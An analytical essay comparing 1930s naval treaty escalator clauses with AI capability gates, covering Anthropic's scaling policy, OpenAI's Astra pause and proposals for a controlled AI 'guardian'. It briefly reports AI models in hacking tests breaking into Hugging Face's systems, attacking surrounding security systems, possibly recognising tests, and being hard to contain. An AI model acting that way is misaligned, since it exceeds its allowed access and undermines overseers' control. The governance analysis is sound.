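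Article 21, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, soon became known as the escalator clause. It let a party exceed its tonnage limits if it considered its security "materially affected" by an outsider's new ships. The party had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it required and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same categories. Neither had to consent, so the party seeking the increase was also its only authorizer.

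Britain invoked the clause on 15 July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. These were 37 ships, all more than 12 years old (Hansard, 1936). The United States announced "very reluctantly" that it would do exactly the same, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936).

A proportionate increase would have given Japan about 28,000 tons of destroyers. According to Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*, it instead kept 11,059 tons of destroyers and took another 15,598 tons in submarines, which Britain's request had not mentioned. Another newspaper report in Papers Past predicted that Washington would treat this as a separate use of the clause, and that Tokyo would cite Soviet submarines in the Pacific as the reason. A guardian's rivals could likewise answer an upgrade to its hacking ability with progress in biological weapons, where the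 guardian might have no lead.

In December 1936 Britain prepared to use the clause again, for five old cruisers. Samuel Hoare, the minister responsible, cited the worsening international situation and national security (Hansard, 1936). These grounds were much looser than the original trigger six years earlier, which was an outsider's new ships.

The treaty of 1936 limited the size of individual ships instead of total tonnage. Japan had walked out of the talks, leaving the United States, Britain and France to sign. Battleships could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns of no more than 14 inches. The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937, and it rose because Japan did not accept it.

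The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, has a new escalator clause in Article 25. It let a party exceed the limits only if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship that exceeded them. The party invoking the clause had to state exactly what it proposed, all the parties had to consult to keep the increase small, and nobody could act until three months after the first notice.

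In early 1938 Japan refused to reveal its building plans. The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), cabled London on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an outsider's ship over the limits. Washington wanted to invoke the clause anyway. In a later telegram, Hull suggested justifying this by saying that Japan's refusal left "no alternative" but to accept reports that it was building such ships. The United States gave formal notice around the end of March. France would use the clause only if another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

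The Americans at first wanted no new ceiling. The US ambassador, Kennedy, reported to Washington that at a meeting in April the French feared that going without one would set off building across Europe, and the British argued that even a high limit was better than none. On 3 May Hull named 45,000 tons as the lowest ceiling the United States could accept. When the British pressed for less, he offered them 45,000 tons or no limit. The three governments signed a protocol for 45,000 tons on 30 June. Britain told the other naval powers that it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that the Europeans would too (Hansard, 1938).

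| Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| British and American destroyers, 1936 | 150,000 tons each | 190,000 tons each |
| Japanese destroyers, 1936 | 105,500 tons | 116,559 tons |
| Japanese submarines, 1936 | 52,700 tons | 68,298 tons |
| Battleship guns, 1937 | 14 inches | 16 inches |
| Size of a battleship, 1938 | 35,000 tons | 45,000 tons |

### Did the clause cause the build-up or record it?

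The American notice mostly responded to an arms race that was already under way. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced over 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, in November 1937, more than four months before the notice. Foreign naval attachés had thought in 1936 that Japan might build battleships of 50,000 tons, and a US State Department telegram passed on a British report that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. The increases of 1936 kept old ships in service, and Hoare told Parliament that the increase he was planning would certainly not affect American or Japanese building.

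The opposite view has some support. Japan's news agency reported in April 1938 that the navy would have to build bigger ships if others exceeded 35,000 tons. This was presumably a cover story, since Japan was already building bigger ships, but it might have been sincere if Japan had kept to the limit. Invoking the clause over a suspicion about Japan also raised the limit for Germany and Italy, which Britain and France had much more reason to fear. Germany signed a protocol in similar terms on the same day as the other three, and Italy joined the new limit in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

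The Second World War makes it hard to judge the longer-term effects. Britain laid down two battleships of about 40,000 tons in 1939 and never finished them. The United States began its 45,000-ton *Iowa* class in 1940, when Europe was already at war.

Treating Japan's silence as evidence turned out to be right, although the Admiralty still had no information in March 1939 about Japanese battleships of even 40,000 to 45,000 tons, according to Hansard's *Japan battleships*. A similar rule for a guardian would give governments a reason to open their projects to inspectors, but it would also cause unnecessary upgrades when harmless projects had commercial or military secrets. The three months of consultation were more clearly useful, because the United States began by demanding no limit and ended by accepting one. Authorizers could do the same by setting the next ceiling in the decision that approves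 an upgrade.

### A guardian that doesn't have to outrun anyone

The best reason to think that the comparison with an arms race is wrong is that a guardian could stop its rivals from building AI, whereas the naval powers could stop one another from building ships only by going to war. If the guardian can hold everyone else at 60 per cent of its own level, it keeps *c* at 0.6, and no challenge ever forces an upgrade.

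Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives rivals another reason to accept this, because the ceiling on their own AI rises with the guardian's capability. If the ceiling were 60 per cent of that capability, an upgrade from 100 to 150 would raise it from 60 to 90. Governments might then ask for upgrades instead of fearing them. The guardian's capability would still grow, and the authorizers would still have to check each new version, but they could refuse a request without losing the guardian's margin over other AI.

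Whether repeated upgrades would restart the arms race depends on whether governments trust the arrangement. Neyman wants the major powers to agree on the night watchman's duties and to verify that its training followed them. A commenter on the post was doubtful, arguing that powerful states could already make very strong commitments with existing technology, for example by agreeing to punish any violator together, and that they have rarely deferred to impartial judges. The obstacle may be that these states don't want to be bound, rather than that they lack the technology.

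For a world with less trust, Neyman suggests that an American and a Chinese night watchman might oversee each other. This recreates the security dilemma, because two guardians can't each be 1.5 times as capable as the other. If each side insists on that margin, the first upgrade from 100 to 150 requires the other side to upgrade to 225, and ten such turns multiply the leading guardian's capability by about 58.

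### The temptation to sabotage

A government that doesn't trust the guardian could sabotage it instead of racing it. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before accepting a large disadvantage, because a superintelligence would threaten that power's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

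Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then open cyberattacks on computer centres and power stations, then missile strikes, and finally a wider conflict. Computer centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

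An upgrade would be a tempting target, since a rival may have a much better chance of stopping the new guardian before it is running than afterwards. Suppose a government rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm it would suffer by launching an attack at 30. An attack during the upgrade has a 40 per cent chance of preventing domination, and an attack afterwards has a 10 per cent chance. If the government is sure that the guardian's owners mean to dominate it, it would attack during the upgrade, because the expected harm prevented is 40, which is more than 30. It would not attack afterwards, because the expected harm prevented is only 10.

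This makes the naval treaty's three-month notice look less attractive, because it tells an enemy how long it has to act. But a secret upgrade that rivals discover halfway through could be worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make their escalation ladders clear and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. They also suggest off-switches under joint control. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence, and a guardian with less to fear from its rivals would need fewer upgrades. Experts disagree widely about how likely such attacks are, and *Demonstrating Restraint* puts Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range.

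### Promises that could survive an upgrade

Partial reassurance can prevent an attack. In the example, attacking early is worthwhile only if the government thinks the guardian's owners are more than 75 per cent likely to dominate it. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes a similar point about the United States. Modest reassurance may be enough because other governments will be unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it first and whether it would use the advantage.

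Making the promise believable is still hard. Spending money to show good intentions does not work, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack and will spend just as much. A promise backed by a penalty can work, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. This is a serious problem for a guardian whose capability keeps growing. Suppose the gain equals its capability and the penalty is 200. The promise is credible at 100 and at 150, but after the second upgrade the gain is 225, which exceeds the penalty. Intentions may also change as new leaders take office or current ones become tempted by power. The authorizers would therefore have to renew and enlarge their guarantees with every upgrade.

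The active shield, one of the paper's more speculative ideas, is a weapon that can fire only after an attack. It would make defence distinguishable from offence, which Jervis thought would ease the security dilemma. A guardian can't work entirely this way, because it has to stop dangerous projects before they lead to an attack. Its builders might still restrict its other powers, for example by barring its robots from a country's territory unless inspectors had confirmed a forbidden project there. Rules about location are easier to check, and harder to get around by deception, than rules about who attacked first.

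Another idea is to back a promise by leaving something valuable in other people's hands. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. For a guardian, the chips added by an upgrade would be the natural choice to place there. The guarantee would then grow with the guardian's capability, and a rival that could switch off the new chips would have less reason to bomb them. But the host could also switch them off for bad reasons, forcing a rollback the authorizers hadn't chosen.

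## What have AI companies' capability gates done under competitive pressure?

Guardians are hypothetical, but people at AI companies already decide whether a system may become more capable while rivals catch up. A capability gate is a rule that stops development or release at a set capability level until someone approves going further. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached their own gates in 2026.

The comparison with a guardian is loose because these models are commercial products with no duty to stop anyone. A company that holds a model back loses sales and may fall behind its competitors, while a guardian without a needed upgrade could lose control of a rival. The companies also don't have to show that a rival's progress has made a stronger model necessary. And each company both proposes and authorizes its own models, since it builds, tests, profits from and approves them.

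### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of safety levels, each with safeguards that a model of a given capability would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

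Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then. The table lists the changes that matter most for a capability gate, based on the policy's change log.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard for the third level no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
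| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, which separates Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | New powers over outside reviews for the company's trustees |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

In May 2025, Anthropic's capability gate worked much as its designers had hoped. The company activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Development continued, but the company had to build the safeguards. Just as it put this standard into effect, it also relaxed it by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the third level had to withstand. Its reason, which may well be right, was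 that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users, so a few employees who could steal a model made little difference.

Version 3.0 was a bigger change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results. The US government had also moved slowly on AI safety, and one company alone might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for higher levels. RAND, a research organisation, had judged in a report that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

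Anthropic decided against defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it now publishes a list of the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and a more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It won't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

The timing is somewhat suspicious because Anthropic replaced the gate as it was approaching it. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. The timing fits the theory that competition loosens gates, but it also fits Anthropic's explanation that nobody could tell where the gate was.

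### A delay that depends on the lead

An appendix to version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

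Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These rules don't cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic would then have no obligation to wait, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

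The lead also limits how long a required delay can last. If Anthropic is five months ahead and stops regarding its lead as significant at two months, it can delay for three months, or for six weeks if its rivals double their pace. Neither figure depends on how long the safety problem takes to solve. Authorizers who applied this rule to a guardian would demand strong evidence while its lead was large and accept weaker evidence as the lead shrank. This is partly reasonable because refusing an upgrade becomes more dangerous as a rival catches up, but later upgrades would also be the hardest to check.

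Anthropic defends the rule by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company repeated this argument in June 2026, when it called for making a coordinated, verifiable pause possible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it conceded that pausing alone would be easier, but thought this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. In the same week, OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

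In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives another reason to stay ahead. He believes a leading company can move other companies towards its safety practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Olle Häggström (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

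The two sides disagree partly about whether anyone would follow a company that stopped. If nobody did, the pause would gain little time and the company might lose its influence. They also disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland expects this to take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, its argument rested on a forecast that a careful developer would pause while careless ones pressed on, which it acknowledged had not yet happened.

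### Who approves what at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its own specialists write the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. After deciding, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold shares in the company.

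The rule is stricter when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve the report. This would be a good rule for a guardian's authorizers too, because someone could make the same argument for almost every upgrade.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally approve a more capable model, can also propose changes to the policy, including its capability gate. The board approves those changes after consulting the trust. The trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, but a more capable model doesn't need any outsider's consent.

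### A threshold met without a stop

The most important gate in the current policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years did before. If the effective computing power behind a model ordinarily grew by a factor of 9 each year, the threshold would be growth by a factor of about 81 in one year.

Version 3.4 specified that the threshold is met only if overall progress becomes faster than before. Suppose other sources of progress slowed, so that a year's work without AI would bring only a factor of 3, and AI restored it to 9. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but the threshold would not be met because overall progress would only have returned to its earlier rate. Anthropic argues that progress in this case might well stay steady instead of accelerating.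 The revision makes sense for detecting runaway growth, but it also lets AI do much more of the research before the gate applies.

The rate was also hard to measure. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. If METR's figure was 2 per cent too low, the acceleration was above 2.

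On 10 November, in documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, since it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Zinner notes that eight days earlier, Anthropic had added an admission to the documents that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. Using a forecast is therefore sensible, for the same reason that a guardian's trigger has to come before the margin runs out. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the evidence behind it is largely secret.

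Version 3.4, apparently still the current version in November, does not require Anthropic to pause at this threshold, whereas the 2023 policy would have required a pause if the company's safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's plans for the threshold include ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. An outside expert must also review any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. The appendix would require a delay if Anthropic were clearly ahead, but Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find.

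Anthropic slowed down that month, though the policy didn't force it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that the delay helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and denied that any security incident had prompted the decision (Avery Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

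Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Its chief executive, Amodei, thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Häggström calculates that even if Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

Lifland's computer model gives estimates on a similar scale. It predicts that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid growth, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though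 Lifland suspects that this figure is slightly too low. These are uncertain medians from one group's model, but they suggest that the time gained by a pause can differ greatly from its length.

### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's gate is part of its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached that level while the company worked out further safeguards.

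In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a separate, unreleased model, then reached the capability gate.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI pauses certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | It announces that it can't rule out Critical capability in Astra and pauses work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
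| 18 August | Its largest planned training run and many Astra tasks are still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is at the Critical level and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI's gate led it to pause parts of its AI development over safety, which Fortune describes as a first for the company. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI acted on preliminary results instead of waiting for certainty, much as a well-designed trigger should work. The company later reported that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff on call were supposed to halt the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false.

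But the pause was partial and short. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller training runs that continued while the largest one was paused. The largest run restarted 21 days after the first announcement and four days before OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. By the time of that confirmation, only some smaller experiments were still paused.

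OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI chose the tests and reported the results itself, and a model as capable as Astra might recognise that it is being tested.

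OpenAI did not say who judged the safeguards sufficient. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to take its findings to that group and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but this doesn't show who approved Astra. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had promised tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations, but its September statement presented mostly its own results and left further details to a document due at launch.

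OpenAI planned to release Astra in stages, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The September statement gave no date, but a version called GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available by November. The gate therefore delayed public access by at most about three months. It is unknown how long Astra would have taken without the gate.

### Conditions that depend on rivals

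Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also had an escape clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI has not invoked this clause in its public statements about Astra.

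Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework in 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That September, it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can greatly accelerate AI research, because such models could be dangerous before release. Google DeepMind has apparently not published a timeline of a model held at one of these thresholds, so the framework doesn't show how the company behaves under pressure, only what rules it has written.

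Each clause seems reasonable by itself, but if three companies are equally close to a dangerous model and each will hold back only if the other two do, all three can go ahead without breaking a promise. Preventing this would require someone to verify what each company was doing, or a government that could bind all of them at once.

OpenAI's clause is still the better model for a guardian. It applies when a rival has already acted, and it requires a public announcement, so others can object. Anthropic's clause about its lead over rivals relies on the company's own estimate of that lead, which is like basing an upgrade decision on the guardian's own threat report.

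### Evaluators without a veto

In the autumn both companies gave outsiders access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

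Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be true, and if so, competition reduces outside scrutiny as well as the time available for it. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and which of its conclusions depended on that evidence.

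These evaluators can inspect a company's work and embarrass the company if it ignores them, but they can't authorize or stop a training run. OpenAI's agreements also came more than two months after it had judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block public releases as well as internal training or use. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects its decisions to be contested, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well.

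### Stronger models behind closed doors

A gate on release doesn't necessarily limit capability. In August, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described two unreleased successors to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Researchers were already using the stronger one heavily to write software and automate engineering work. A model kept from the public can therefore help build the next one, so the company can keep advancing without releasing a new model.

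On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

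The report relies on insiders' views and can't establish how dangerous the models are. But it raises the possibility that a guardian's operators would build and test an upgraded version, fail to get approval, and keep using it for research because it isn't officially in service. To prevent this, the authorizers would need to control each version's training and internal use as well as its activation. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step toward such control, and the company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

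### How long the gates held

Put together, the documented pauses are short, and none of them stopped everything.

| Pause | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Certain frontier training at OpenAI | Two weeks | Other research, some of it under new controls |
| OpenAI's largest training run | More than two weeks | Smaller runs and tests |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Other research on capabilities |
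| Use of each new frontier model for research at Anthropic | 14 days | Research with older models |

Even these pauses could significantly reduce a guardian's lead. A six-week pause would cut a margin of 1.5 to about 1.39 if the strongest rival's capability doubled every year, and to about 1.08 if it doubled every 89 days.

Rivals' progress has clearly influenced the written rules. Anthropic rewrote its policy because of what competitors might do, and all three companies have made some of their precautions depend on what other companies do. The effect on actual decisions is harder to trace. Amodei's choice of 14 days over the recommended 60 to 90 may reflect competitive pressure, but both companies also slowed down in 2026 while the race was close. Hacking incidents, worried staff and public criticism may have pushed them toward caution. Anthropic's policy did not require its longest pause,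 so a company's formal gate can be a poor guide to what its leaders will do. Leaders could use the same discretion to resume early.

These few cases, from two American companies over a few months, leave much unknown. The public learns mainly about pauses that a company decides to announce. Neither company has publicly and permanently refused a major increase in capability, so we cannot tell whether either could keep up a long refusal while a rival overtook it. The absence of a catastrophe also does not show that the approvals were right. If Anthropic's safeguards decision in May 2025 and OpenAI's approval of Astra had each carried an independent 20 per cent risk of disaster, there would still have been a 64 per cent chance that neither led to one.
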